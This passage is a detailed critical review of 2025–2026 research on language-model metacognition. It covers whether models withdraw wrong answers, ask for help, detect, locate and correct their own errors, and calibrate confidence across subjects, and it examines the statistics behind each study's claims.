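- Five showed blanket confidence. They kept nearly every answer, right or wrong, and almost always answered directly. Four were Gemini models and the fifth was Qwen 80B Think.
- DeepSeek-R1 showed blanket withdrawal. It withdrew 91 to 99 per cent of its answers, even though it got everything right on four of the tasks.
- Eight showed selective sensitivity, with average withdraw deltas of at least +15 points.

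The other six models fitted none of these profiles overall. Cacioli chose the cut-offs for convenience, and moving them by five points would reclassify nine or ten of the 20 models. So the profiles are useful descriptions, but they don't mark natural divisions between models.

The contrast between choices made before and after answering is clearest in four models:

| Model | Average withdraw delta, after answering | Answered directly, without help |
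|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +39.4 points | 98.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +31.6 points | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | +27.9 points | 98.6% |
| Gemma 27B | +10.9 points | 36.1% |

Sonnet was the best of the 20 models at withdrawing its wrong answers while keeping its right ones, but it almost never asked for help in advance. Gemma was much less selective about which answers it withdrew, and it answered only about a third of the items directly. Cacioli concludes that Sonnet and GPT-5.4 monitor but don't regulate, Gemma regulates but doesn't monitor well, and Haiku does both.

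The payoffs in the sixth task suggest a less dramatic interpretation of Sonnet's behaviour. A correct direct answer earned full credit, asking for a hint earned half, and declining earned a quarter. Even if a hint guaranteed success, answering directly was the better choice whenever the model's chance of being right was above 50 per cent. Sonnet's score of 0.910 on the 72 items implies that it got about 65 of its 71 direct answers right. If it had foreseen all six mistakes and asked for hints, it would have gained only three points out of 72.

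For a model that is usually right, answering nearly everything is therefore close to the best policy. Among the 11 models whose scores Cacioli tabulates, Gemini 3 Flash, one of the models with blanket confidence, scored highest on this task (0.939). A fairer test of foresight would use questions that each model gets wrong about half the time.

Sonnet's +39.4 is also less reliable than it looks. Its delta was +93.0 on the executive-function task, which includes questions such as whether 0.000999 is larger than 0.00100. But it answered 97.7 per cent of the 88 items correctly, so it made only two mistakes, and it must have withdrawn both, along with six right answers. If it had kept one of the two mistakes, its delta on this task would have fallen to about +43, and its average over the five tasks by about 10 points. It would still have been clearly selective, but it would no longer have led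 the other models.

### Are the two choices independent?

Across all 20 models, the correlation between the withdraw delta and the rate of answering directly was 0.17, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.57. The data are therefore compatible with no relationship, a slight negative one or a fairly strong positive one. Cacioli calculates that a study of 20 models would detect a true correlation of 0.5 only 62 per cent of the time, and one of 0.3 only 25 per cent of the time. He accepts that the result does not establish independence. The interval also includes 0.55, the correlation that two tests of a single ability would give if they had the modest reliabilities in the earlier example.

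The rank correlation was −0.14. The two standard methods disagree about the sign of the relationship, probably because a few extreme models have a large influence. At least seven models answered directly on 97 per cent or more of the items, and DeepSeek-R1 declined 98.6 per cent of them, which leaves little ordinary variation from which to estimate a correlation.

More importantly, the withdraw delta measures whether a model's decisions separate right answers from wrong ones, whereas the rate of answering directly measures only how often the model answers without asking for help. Two models with the same estimates of their chances of being right could have very different rates if one were more cautious. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to take the share of hard questions on which a model asks for help, subtract the same share for easy questions, and use the same questions for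 the decisions before and after answering.

Cacioli therefore relies mainly on individual models such as Sonnet and Gemma. These models show something like a double dissociation, but the payoffs and a difference in caution could explain much of it. The battery supports the weaker claim that how selectively a model withdraws answers does not predict how willing it is to ask for help. It remains unclear whether the two behaviors rely on separate monitors.

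### Is it "monitoring without control"?

Cacioli describes the models that keep every answer as consistent with monitoring without control, in which a model detects its errors but does not act on them. Nelson and Narens recognised this possibility. But the models would make the same choices if they could not detect which of their answers were wrong.

In the learning task, for example, 17 of the 20 models got all six trick questions wrong, kept every answer and bet on every one. Nothing in this pattern suggests that they noticed a mistake and ignored it. To show monitoring without control, researchers would need separate evidence of monitoring, such as lower token probabilities for the answers a model wrongly keeps.

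A third possibility is that the models monitor their answers but see no reason to withdraw any. "Keep or withdraw?" has no obvious payoff, and a highly accurate model may reasonably keep an answer that it considers 70 per cent likely to be right. (In a later analysis of the same data, Cacioli (2026), in *Before You Interpret the Profile*, screened for such response styles and judged four models' choices uninterpretable.)

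The label matters because it affects the remedy. A model that can tell which of its answers are doubtful needs a better rule for acting on that information, but such a rule won't help a model that can't tell.

### MIRROR and the gap between knowing and doing

In the single-author preprint *MIRROR*, Wang (2026) claims to have found a gap between what models know about their weaknesses and what they do. The study covers 16 models and about 250,000 combinations of model, question and condition. Wang put the same questions to the models in five ways. In four separate versions, the models could bet between 1 and 10 points on an answer, skip a question for a guaranteed point, choose between a hard question and an easy one, or use tools that included asking an expert. In the fifth, they simply answered, and Wang counted signs of hesitation in the text.

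If a single estimate of confidence drove all five signals, they should agree about which questions are hard for a given model, but they mostly did not. For the eight models with enough data, the average rank correlation between the signals ranged from −0.06 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.36 for DeepSeek-R1. This is some evidence against a single estimate, though skips and cautious phrases are crude signals, and noise in them would also weaken the correlations.

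The main experiment used 597 tasks, each with two parts that required different skills. Wang defined a model's weak areas as those where its earlier accuracy was below its own median. The confident failure rate is the share of parts in weak areas that the model attempted by itself and got wrong. Parts that it passed on do not count as failures.

In the first of four conditions, the model received no information about its abilities. In the second, it saw its own calibration scores from the earlier tests. In the third, it also received instructions on how to act on those scores. In the fourth, an outside system used the scores to decide which parts the model could attempt.

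| Condition | Confident failure rate | Parts the model attempted alone | Share of those it got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.600 | 89.8% | 36% |
| Its own scores | 0.605 | 84.7% | 37% |
| Scores and instructions | 0.514 | 76.5% | 38% |
| Outside system decides | 0.143 | 45.7% | 46% |

The first column of figures shows averages across all 16 models. The other two come from an analysis of 11 models, and the last is calculated by dividing one of Wang's figures by another.

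Showing the models their own scores did not significantly improve their performance. Instructions helped somewhat, but the last column suggests that they mainly made the models more cautious. If the instructions had helped the models identify the parts they were likely to fail, accuracy on the remaining parts should have risen noticeably, but it rose by only about one or two percentage points, not much more than if the models had passed on parts at random.

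The large improvement in the fourth condition is weak evidence of self-knowledge. A model can't fail confidently at something it isn't allowed to attempt, so taking away parts in its weak areas necessarily lowers this measure. Of the parts passed on, 38.7 per cent were ones the model would have got right. The constraint may still be worthwhile, because in a separate analysis overall success rose from 37 to 47 per cent even though whoever received these parts was right only half the time.

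This experiment is also missing data for 28 per cent of its parts because requests to the models failed. Counting all the missing results as wrong reduces the improvement from about 73 to about 56 per cent, which is still large.

### Did the models know their weak areas?

Wang concludes that models have partial, better-than-chance knowledge of their weak areas, and that they are limited mainly by control, meaning how well they act on that knowledge. The conclusion about control depends on models having this knowledge, and there is little evidence that they do.

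Wang's main measure of self-knowledge is the absolute difference between a model's accuracy when it has to place a bet and its accuracy when it answers freely. The calculation doesn't use the size of the bet. The difference was positive in all 16 models, which shows that changing the format of a question changes how often models answer correctly. This isn't evidence of overconfidence, because an absolute difference can't be negative.

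The weak areas also come from test results, not from anything the models said or did to identify them. A high failure rate in the first condition shows that models go ahead where they are weak, but not that they know they are weak there. The second condition is better evidence of a failure to act, because the models had that information. Even so, a model can't tell from an average for a whole area whether it will fail at a particular part.

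One of Wang's own comparisons suggests poor monitoring. An outside system handed off the same share of parts as before, about 48 per cent, but chose those on which a model's confidence was lowest. Confident failures in weak areas fell by 50 per cent, compared with the roughly 48 per cent expected from choosing parts at random. The reduction was 56 per cent on a narrower set of trials, so confidence carried some information about which parts would go wrong, but too little for even a controller that always followed it to do well.

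Results were similar when models judged their own success on tasks that combined two skills. Every model's average confidence was above 73 per cent, but none got more than 54 per cent of the tasks right. Wang acknowledges that behaviour alone can't show whether a model lacks the information when it acts or has it but doesn't use it.

### Where confidence does guide action

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) provides stronger evidence that models can act on their confidence. Researchers first measured Gemma 27B's confidence in its answers, then gave it the option of abstaining. Over 1,000 trials, it abstained more often when its confidence had been low. In a later phase, they told it the minimum confidence it needed to answer, and it abstained more often as they raised this threshold.

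However, the model gave its own confidence too little weight. An increase of one percentage point in confidence offset an increase of only about 0.66 points in the threshold, which made the model somewhat too cautious. This result shows an imperfect connection between monitoring and control. It is easier to interpret than the behavior of a model that keeps every answer, because the researchers measured confidence separately and varied the threshold themselves. Cacioli's battery classified a Gemma model of the same size as one that regulates but does not monitor well. The disagreement suggests that such classifications depend heavily on the test.

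Control also seems easy to change. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that models varied greatly in how readily they passed decisions on, and that neither size nor architecture explained the variation. Some overestimated their accuracy and others underestimated it. Training a model on examples of step-by-step reasoning made its decisions nearly optimal, even when the researchers changed the relative penalties for making a mistake and for passing the decision on. If ordinary training can do this, a model may often fail to ask for help because of what its developers rewarded, rather than because it lacks a capacity.

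## Finding, locating and correcting a mistake

A model can withdraw a wrong answer without repairing the mistake. Repairing it can involve noticing that the answer is wrong (detection), finding where the working went wrong (localisation) and producing a correct answer (correction).

Suppose a school buys 6 boxes of 14 pencils, gives away 24 pencils and divides the rest equally among 5 classes. A researcher shows a model this solution, with an error planted in the first step:

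1. 6 × 14 = 94
2. 94 − 24 = 70
3. 70 ÷ 5 = 14 pencils per class

The right answer is 12, because 6 × 14 is 84. A model might detect that 14 is wrong but attribute the error to the division. It might identify step 1 as the mistake but recalculate 6 × 14 as 89, and finish with 13. Or it might ignore the working, solve the problem from scratch and answer 12 without mentioning the 94. So a model can detect a mistake without locating it, locate it without correcting it, and correct it without showing that it noticed it.

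### Do weaker models correct more of their mistakes?

Li (2026) set out to measure finding, locating and correcting a mistake separately in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, a preprint from January. Three older models attempted 500 of the more complex problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. Li then gave each model back its incorrect solutions.

| | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude-3-Haiku |
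|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved at first | 94.0% | 66.4% | 70.4% |
| Wrong solutions | 30 | 168 | 148 |
| Said the solution was wrong | 56.7% | 81.5% | 10.1% |
| Corrected it when asked to check | 16.7% | 26.8% | 29.1% |
| Corrected it with a hint about location | 26.7% | 15.5% | 12.8% |
| Corrected it within three rounds | 20.0% | 67.9% | 60.8% |

The table has no row for localisation because Li reports no score for it. The models located their mistakes only to supply the hints. Li concludes that these hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek corrected eight solutions with them and five without. The other two models did worse with them, perhaps because their hints pointed to the wrong step.

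The detection rates are also hard to interpret, because Li did not ask the models about their correct solutions. GPT-3.5 may be good at spotting its errors, or it may call most solutions wrong when asked to look for errors. Claude may approve nearly every solution.

Li's main claim is that weaker models correct a larger share of their mistakes. The evidence from a single attempt is weak. The two weaker models together corrected 28 per cent of their errors. If DeepSeek's true rate were the same, it would still correct five or fewer of its 30 errors about one time in eight. The difference over three rounds is much too large to be due to chance. However, every solution in the test was wrong, so changing an answer could not lower a model's score, and three rounds gave it several chances to hit on the right one.

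Even if the difference is real, the stronger model may just have harder errors left. Li also proposes this explanation, and supports it with the finding that 62 per cent of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, compared with 22 per cent of DeepSeek's. But the models classified their own errors, and nobody checked the labels.

Suppose GPT-3.5 failed the same 30 problems as DeepSeek and also corrected only five of them. It would then need to correct just 40 of its other 138 errors, or 29 per cent, to reach its overall rate of 26.8 per cent. The two models would be equally good at correcting the errors they shared, and GPT-3.5 would look better only because it also failed some easier problems.

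Testing this requires giving a weaker and a stronger model the same errors. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) did this with planted errors, and its results include two related reasoning models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. When the error was in the model's own response, the larger model reached the right answer more often in all three sets of problems: 85 against 46 per cent for trivial questions, 92 against 60 per cent for school maths, and 66 against 49 per cent for harder maths. This is only one pair of models, but the difference is in the opposite direction to Li's result, as we'd expect if Li's stronger model faced harder errors.

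Stronger models' errors also seem harder for other models to spot. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked solutions to difficult maths problems step by step. All three found it easier to identify errors by Claude, the weakest of the three, than errors by the other two. Gemini did worst when checking its own solutions, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's difficulty may not be specific to checking its own work.

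Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* that models that were better at solving problems were more likely to approve their own wrong solutions, but slightly less likely to approve wrong solutions from other model families. One reason may be that strong reasoning models have already checked their work, and a mistake that survives a model's first check will often survive a second by the same model. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 per cent of solutions from the Qwen3 models and 73 per cent from the DeepSeek models, compared with 1 to 2 per cent from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

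### Locating the mistake

There is less evidence on locating mistakes. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models reasoned in separate, marked steps and then looked for their first mistake. Larger models usually picked the right step or one close to it. Smaller models more often missed the first mistake and picked a later step. This made their corrections worse, because they restarted from working that already contained an error. In the pencil example, a model that picks the division as the first mistake will keep the 94 and get the answer wrong again.

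The "right step" in this study was the one that three models agreed on or, when they disagreed, the earliest one that any of them picked. The scores therefore measure agreement with other models, which could miss the same errors as the model being tested.

In a 2024 study by Tyen and colleagues, cited in *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026), models could correct a mistake once they knew where it was, but could not find it themselves. This result fits the drop in two of Li's models, whose hints came from their own attempts to locate mistakes. It also fits the simple explanation that finding a mistake in a long solution is harder than redoing one step.

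### What confidence predicts

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (April 2026) follows individual answers from detection to correction. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions and stated its confidence. It then judged whether each answer was correct and gave a second answer.

The model approved 98 per cent of its right answers and 68 per cent of its wrong ones. It changed 97 per cent of the answers it recognised as wrong, and 27 per cent of the wrong answers it had approved. Its new answers were right only about a third of the time, whether or not it had recognised the error.

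The model's stated confidence shows the same split. Its AUROC was 0.70 (0.5 is chance) for predicting which wrong answers the model would recognise as wrong, but only 0.52 for predicting which of the model's changes to 856 wrong answers would succeed.

The researchers also trained probes on the model's internal activity at the line break just after the answer, before the model had processed the instruction to check it. The probes predicted which errors the model would detect with an AUROC of 0.96, so its verdict was largely settled by then. To test whether this activity influences the verdict, the researchers removed the information about the answer from the model's input, which almost eliminated error detection. Restoring only the activity at the line break recovered about three-quarters of the model's error detection. They did not run this test for correction.

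The probe predicted successful corrections with an AUROC of 0.61. This suggests that the model has some information about whether it knows a better answer, and that its stated confidence doesn't reflect this information. However, a simple statistical model that used only the words and lengths of the questions and answers reached 0.585 at predicting whether second answers were correct, though perhaps on a broader set. The effect was somewhat clearer in a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, with 0.68 for the probe and 0.58 for the model's outward behaviour. I take these results as tentative evidence of a weak signal.

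### The same mistake in someone else's work

Models often catch a mistake more readily when it appears to be someone else's. Tsui planted identical errors either in a model's own response or in the user's message, and calculated a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's response ÷ share corrected in the user's message)

A model that corrects 80 per cent of errors in the user's message and 28 per cent in its own response has a blind spot of 65 per cent. The average blind spot for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5 per cent. Reasoning models had small or negative blind spots.

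These models had the knowledge to correct many of the errors. But a model has to reply when the error is in the user's message, whereas it can naturally stop when its own response already contains an answer. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of whose error it is from the effect of where it appears in the conversation. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89 per cent on average, which suggests that many models had stopped before checking.

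Chen and colleagues dealt with this problem by telling the model to check its reasoning in every condition. They planted a false claim in its private reasoning and, in some conditions, repeated the claim word for word as a user message, a tool output or an entry in a memory store. They tested 12 combinations of model and subject, with 30 problems each. In ten of these, repeating the claim in at least one of these forms significantly increased how often the model said it was wrong, by 23 to 93 percentage points. On maths problems, Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the claim when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but rejected it 87 per cent of the time when it also appeared as a memory.

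Repeating a claim also draws attention to it, so part of this effect might come from telling the model where to look. In Qwen2.5-72B, repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate by 7 points, which was not significant. Putting the repeated claim in a wrapper without a role raised the rate from 17 to 40 per cent, and labelling the claim as a memory raised it to 70 per cent. Singling out the claim therefore helped, and so did changing its apparent source. Similarly, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were more confident in answers presented as their own.

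The new labels mostly changed what the models said about the false claim, and made no significant difference to their final answers. Chen and colleagues counted a success only if the model named the false claim and rejected it. Models often reached the right answer without doing so, like the model that answers 12 and never mentions the 94.

Another difference between planted errors and real ones is that the model often knows the correct answer when an error is planted. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them, and may have caught some because they looked again rather than because the mistakes were attributed to the user. A model that makes a mistake because it doesn't know the answer will usually miss that mistake no matter whose work it appears in.

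*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence for this from six open models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had produced them. After allowing for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, each model's odds of accepting an error were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when the error was its own. At these ratios, a model that accepted half of the other models' errors would accept 70 to 90 per cent of its own.

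There were no labels, so they can't explain this result. When the models solved the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, they gave the same or a compatible answer 79 per cent of the time. They were probably checking their answers with the same faulty reading of the image that had produced them. Gemma's results on trivia have the same problem. It approved 59 per cent of its own wrong answers and 31 per cent of plausible wrong answers that another model had written, but its own errors came only from questions it had failed, while the other set included many questions it could answer.

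Lu and colleagues estimated how much accuracy would rise if a model kept producing solutions until a checker accepted one. For example, if 70 per cent of solutions are right, and the checker accepts 90 per cent of the right ones and 40 per cent of the wrong ones, then 84 per cent of the accepted solutions are right (0.63 ÷ 0.75), a gain of 14 percentage points. In their tests, the gain was smallest when a model checked its own work and largest when the checker came from a different model family.

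### Explaining a mistake afterwards

A model can also explain a mistake after someone has pointed it out. In the case study *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) had six models match three handwritten exam answers about happiness to their writers, aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal. In 603 sessions, Lee then told the model who had written each answer and asked it to explain its choices.

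DeepSeek V4 used a form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more than any other model. Yet in the separate sessions where it saw the texts without any background, its accuracy was the lowest of the six models, at 23 per cent (guessing would give 33), and its average confidence was the highest, at 88 per cent. It attributed the 17-year-old's answer to one of the adults in 38 of 42 sessions.

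As Lee points out, the model had no chance to learn from its explanations, because nothing carried over from one session to the next. The explanations might even be correct, since a person can know that they stereotype and still do it. But the study does show that a fluent account of a mistake is no sign that the model will avoid it. Some of the difference between models is stylistic. GPT-4o was about as inaccurate as DeepSeek but mentioned stereotypes in only two of 114 explanations, while DeepSeek opened 108 of its explanations by thanking the user. The study can't support much more than this, because it used three texts and a count of word forms.

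A better test would check the explanation against the model's choices. If the explanation is that formal language misled the model, researchers could rewrite the teenager's answer in casual language and see whether the model then attributes it to the teenager. If the model's choice doesn't change, the explanation, though plausible, is probably wrong.

### Which abilities separate

There is a good case for separating detection from correction. Gemma detected many errors that it couldn't fix, and the models that Chen and colleagues tested often reached the right answer without naming the error, which should be rare if correction were just a harder version of detection. But this separation is weak evidence for two kinds of self-knowledge, because what correction needs beyond detection is mostly knowledge of the subject. Someone who doubts that Sydney is the capital of Australia can't correct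 the answer without knowing about Canberra, however well they know their own mind.

A difference in difficulty between detecting and locating mistakes is enough to explain the results so far. A double dissociation would require finding some models that can locate a mistake when told there is one but don't notice it unprompted, and others that notice mistakes but can't locate them.

The difference between how well models judge their own errors and other people's doesn't require a separate capacity for self-monitoring either. In most of these studies, models are worse at judging their own work, whereas a private signal of correctness would make them better at it. They do worse partly because of how the conversation labels the work and partly because they check their answers with the same knowledge that produced them.

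## Whether scores rise and fall together across subjects and models

If a language model assesses its answers the same way in every subject, models that assess theirs accurately in law should tend to do so in chemistry too. Researchers can test this by giving many models the same questions in several subjects. Comparing the models question by question helps to show whether a model's confidence reflects its own abilities or how hard the question is for models in general.

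### Six subject areas

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 33 models, including versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen, on 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions. Cacioli sorted the questions into six areas of 250. Each model answered each question and gave its confidence from 0 to 100. Cacioli then calculated an AUROC for each model in each area, which measures how well the model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

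| Area | Average AUROC | Best area for | Worst area for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional knowledge | 0.750 | 15 models | No models |
| Factual recall | 0.703 | 7 | 5 |
| Social and moral questions | 0.697 | 4 | 9 |
| Humanities | 0.688 | 4 | 4 |
| Natural science | 0.662 | 1 | 8 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 2 | 7 |

Professional knowledge, such as law, medicine and accounting, ranked first every time Cacioli resampled the questions, and its lead over every area except factual recall was statistically reliable. Natural science and formal reasoning were too close to rank. Difficulty doesn't explain the order in any simple way, because the models got the fewest questions right in professional knowledge (83 per cent) and the most in the humanities (92 per cent). Cacioli suggests, but didn't test, that a professional question often depends on a specific fact that a model either has or lacks,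 whereas a chain of reasoning can reach a wrong answer through plausible steps.

When most models share the same order of subjects, that order mainly reflects the questions. A single monitor would produce it if professional questions gave it better evidence than scientific ones. Similarly, patients with neglect may notice a misread sentence more easily than a badly marked line. If some models were reliably better at judging their answers in law and others in chemistry, that would be evidence for separate monitors.

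To find out how repeatable the scores were, Cacioli split the questions randomly into halves and scored each half separately. The models' overall AUROCs correlated at 0.868 between the halves. He also compared the shape of each model's six-area profile in one half with its shape in the other, and here the median correlation was only 0.157, or 0.076 by a second calculation. (The first version of the atlas, *Domain-level metacognitive monitoring in frontier LLMs* (2026), gave 0.893 for the overall scores and 0.184 for the profiles. Cacioli recalculated them after finding that 980 of one model's confidence figures were a default of 50 that his own software had filled in.)

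The atlas supports the claim that Claude Opus 4.6, with an overall AUROC of 0.806, separates its right and wrong answers on this exam better than Gemma 3 27B, with 0.565. Opus made only eight mistakes in the humanities, too few to support the claim that it is worse at this there than in social questions. Its AUROC in the humanities could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.94. The typical model made about 20 mistakes in each area, so each half of an area's questions contains about ten.

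The low correlation between profiles therefore shows only that 1,500 questions are too few to reveal any particular strengths the models have. By the standard formula relating reliability to test length, a profile based on all 1,500 questions has a reliability of about 0.27. Raising that to 0.8 would take about 11 times as many questions, more than the 13,869 Cacioli had to choose from.

Profiles of models from the same developer resembled each other more than profiles of models from different developers (average correlations of 0.41 and 0.09), which suggests that the profiles aren't pure noise. But every model answered the same questions, and related models may miss the same ones, so some of this resemblance may come from the choice of questions. The six areas are also rather arbitrary, since scores in two subjects from the same area were no more closely related than scores in two subjects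 from different areas.

The 0.868 figure doesn't show whether the ability is general, because each half contained all six areas. Correlations between areas are more informative. Calculated from Cacioli's published scores, they are about 0.6 for each pairing of professional knowledge, formal reasoning and natural science. If roughly a quarter of the variation in each area is noise, as the margins of error suggest, the true correlations are nearer 0.8. However, the four Gemma 3 models did poorly in every area, and without them the observed correlations fall to between about 0.35 and 0.53. The ranking of models can change even between two sets of trivia questions, as it did in Cacioli's study of four small open models.

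General competence could also produce these correlations, because AUROC can rise without any improvement in monitoring. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.771 on the atlas, far above Gemma 3 27B. It correctly answered 83 per cent of the questions on which the older model had been confidently wrong, but its confidence hardly fell on those it still missed, so its monitoring had not improved much. Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, seems to monitor its errors better than Opus 4.1, because its average confidence on the mistakes that remained fell from 89 to 81.

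### Five subjects in MEDLEY-BENCH

Abtahi, Karbalaie and colleagues (2026), in *MEDLEY-BENCH*, report much closer agreement between subjects. They tested 35 models on 130 cases in medical diagnosis, troubleshooting, code review, system design and statistical reasoning. They designed 100 of the cases to have no single right answer, so the benchmark mostly measures how a model revises its opinions, not whether it knows when it is wrong. Each case has three steps:

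1. The model analyses the case alone and states its confidence in five claims.
2. It reviews its analysis with a checklist, which asks for its least certain claim, the best argument against its most confident claim, and any contradictions.
3. It sees its first analysis again, along with the opinions of eight other models and a summary of the majority view, and makes another revision.

The change between the first two steps is meant to measure private reconsideration, and the change between the last two is meant to measure the influence of others. Much of the private reconsideration is a response to the checklist. In a test, five models revised 96 per cent of their claims with the checklist and 37 per cent without it.

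The summary score combines three marks out of 100. Updating covers whether a model changes its confidence where it should and by sensible amounts. Robustness covers whether it resists a wrong majority and accepts a correct one. Articulation covers how well it explains itself, for instance by restating opposing arguments fairly and admitting flaws in its own reasoning.

score = ∛(updating × robustness × articulation) × (0.85 + 0.15 × balance)

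Balance is 1 minus the ratio of the three marks' standard deviation to their average, so it is higher when the marks are closer together. Claude Haiku 4.5 came first with marks of 57.9, 56.8 and 78.9. Their geometric mean is 63.8, and the balance term reduces this by about 2 per cent, to close to the published score of 62.2.

Rank correlations between the five subjects ranged from 0.72 to 0.92. Abtahi and colleagues see this as evidence of a general metacognitive capacity and compare it with research on people, but the evidence for such a capacity in people is mixed.

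A simpler reason for the correlations between subjects may be that some models write better explanations in every subject. Other language models rated the explanations on ten qualities, and a single factor, which Abtahi and colleagues call a general articulation factor, accounted for 80 per cent of the variation between models. This doesn't prove that articulation produces the correlations, because they calculated those from the summary score, and articulation counts for only a third of that score.

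But articulation varies far more than the other two marks. Among the 34 models that completed every case, it ranged from 42.9 to 78.9, while updating ranged from 49.9 to 60.3 and robustness from 51.3 to 60.1. As a result, the summary score correlates at 0.96 with articulation across these models. The correlations between subjects may mostly show that a model that writes well about a diagnosis also writes well about code. Recalculating them from updating and robustness alone would help check this, because those two marks depend almost entirely on fixed rules.

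Updating and robustness are almost unrelated in the published table, with a correlation of about −0.1 and a margin of error of about ±0.33. They may be separate skills, or the differences between models may be too small to measure well.

Abtahi and colleagues tried to remove the articulation factor by building profiles within each model. They sorted the ten ratings into four abilities (monitoring, control, evaluation and self-regulation), then subtracted the model's average rating on each case. Claude models then looked relatively strong in monitoring, GPT-5.4 in control and Gemma models in self-regulation. The correlation between abilities fell from 0.88 to −0.32, which Abtahi and colleagues interpret as specialisation that the general factor had hidden. However, the subtraction alone could have produced this figure, because four equally variable scores that must add up to zero have an average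 correlation of −0.33.

They also report that evaluation, or judging the quality of reasoning, was the weakest ability in all 35 models. But in their main table, five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, score lower on another ability. Subtracting the same amount from all four scores shouldn't explain this, because it wouldn't change their order. The other 30 models may score lowest on evaluation only because the judges marked it more strictly.

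### Do models know themselves or just the questions?

The atlas and MEDLEY-BENCH compare scores for whole subjects. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, a May 2026 preprint, Moran and Whiting instead examined which individual questions each model thought it could answer, to test whether a model has any knowledge of its own abilities beyond a sense of difficulty that it shares with other models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) points out that lower confidence on questions that seem hard may make a model more reliable in practice without reflecting any self-knowledge.

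Moran and Whiting tested 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1-70B to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on six sets of questions. Before attempting a question, each model gave a yes-or-no prediction of whether it could answer correctly without extra help. For SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the help was the passage. For mathematics, it was a worked solution with the answer removed. On five of the six sets, models that had succeeded with the help also judged whether they could have succeeded without it.

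Yes/no answers are hard to compare across models because some models answer yes more readily than others. Suppose two models rank 100 questions in the same order of difficulty, but model A answers yes to the easiest 80 and model B to the easiest 20. The ordinary correlation between their answers is only 0.25. Tetrachoric correlation corrects for this by assuming that each model has a hidden level of confidence, which follows a bell curve, and answers yes whenever that level passes a threshold. It then estimates the correlation between the hidden confidence levels. Here the estimate is 1, because A answers yes to every question on which the models disagree.

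Moran and Whiting used these correlations in a factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden variables that could explain why many measurements are correlated. If all the models use one scale of difficulty, a single factor should explain most of the correlation. They scored every question on the main factor in the models' confidence and on the main factor in their performance, then correlated the two. They repeated this with only the contested questions, those that 10 to 90 per cent of the models thought they could answer and 10 to 90 per cent answered correctly.

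| Questions | First factor's share | Second factor's share | Confidence–performance link, all questions | Link, contested questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 55% | 29% | 0.591 | 0.230 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam subjects) | 48% | 17% | 0.376 | 0.189 |
| LegalBench (contracts) | 36% | 31% | 0.038 | −0.028 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 25% | 12% | 0.209 | 0.000 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) | 36% | 21% | 0.431 | 0.075 |
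| SciCode (scientific programming) | 37% | 18% | 0.277 | 0.149 |

On SQuAD, the models largely agreed about which questions they could answer and differed mainly in how readily they answered yes. The pattern was similar but weaker on MMLU-Pro. LegalBench had two factors of nearly equal size, although Moran and Whiting suspect that models which answered yes or no to almost everything inflated the second factor. The results on the last three sets violated the method's assumptions, so Moran and Whiting treat those factors as exploratory.

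A model's readiness to say yes was also fairly consistent across sets of questions, with a typical correlation of about 0.5, which is good evidence of a response style.

The drop from 0.591 to 0.230 on SQuAD suggests that the models mostly recognised questions that nearly all of them would get right or wrong. On contested questions, Moran and Whiting think confidence followed surface features such as length and vocabulary. But part of the drop is a statistical effect, because discarding the easiest and hardest questions weakens almost any correlation. In research by Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues, people's predictions similarly looked worthless for questions they had ranked close together. The paper also leaves unclear how many questions the filter removed, since it gives 1,015 remaining from a set of 1,000. In an exception to the general pattern, the link hardly changed, from 0.360 to 0.344,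 when models judged MATH problems after succeeding with help.

### Comparing models in pairs

A shared sense of difficulty doesn't rule out some private knowledge on top of it. Moran and Whiting looked for this with what they call pairwise calibration. Suppose Claude says it can answer a question and Gemini says it can't. If each knows its own abilities, Claude should be right and Gemini wrong more often than the reverse. A simple model of confidence shows why the comparison is useful:

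- Claude's confidence = shared sense of difficulty + Claude's private knowledge
- Gemini's confidence = shared sense of difficulty + Gemini's private knowledge
- difference = Claude's private knowledge − Gemini's private knowledge

Moran and Whiting calculated Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, between the difference in confidence and the difference in performance for every pair of models. Taking differences cancels out the part the models share. The average tau was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on Omni-MATH and 0.072 on MATH. These values were slightly higher than chance, but knowing which of two models was more confident barely helped predict which would do better.

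Even a small positive tau may not reflect self-knowledge. If Claude is the better model overall and also says yes more often, the difference in confidence will predict the difference in performance, even if neither model's confidence is related to its accuracy on particular questions. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, tau fell to about zero on every set except MATH.

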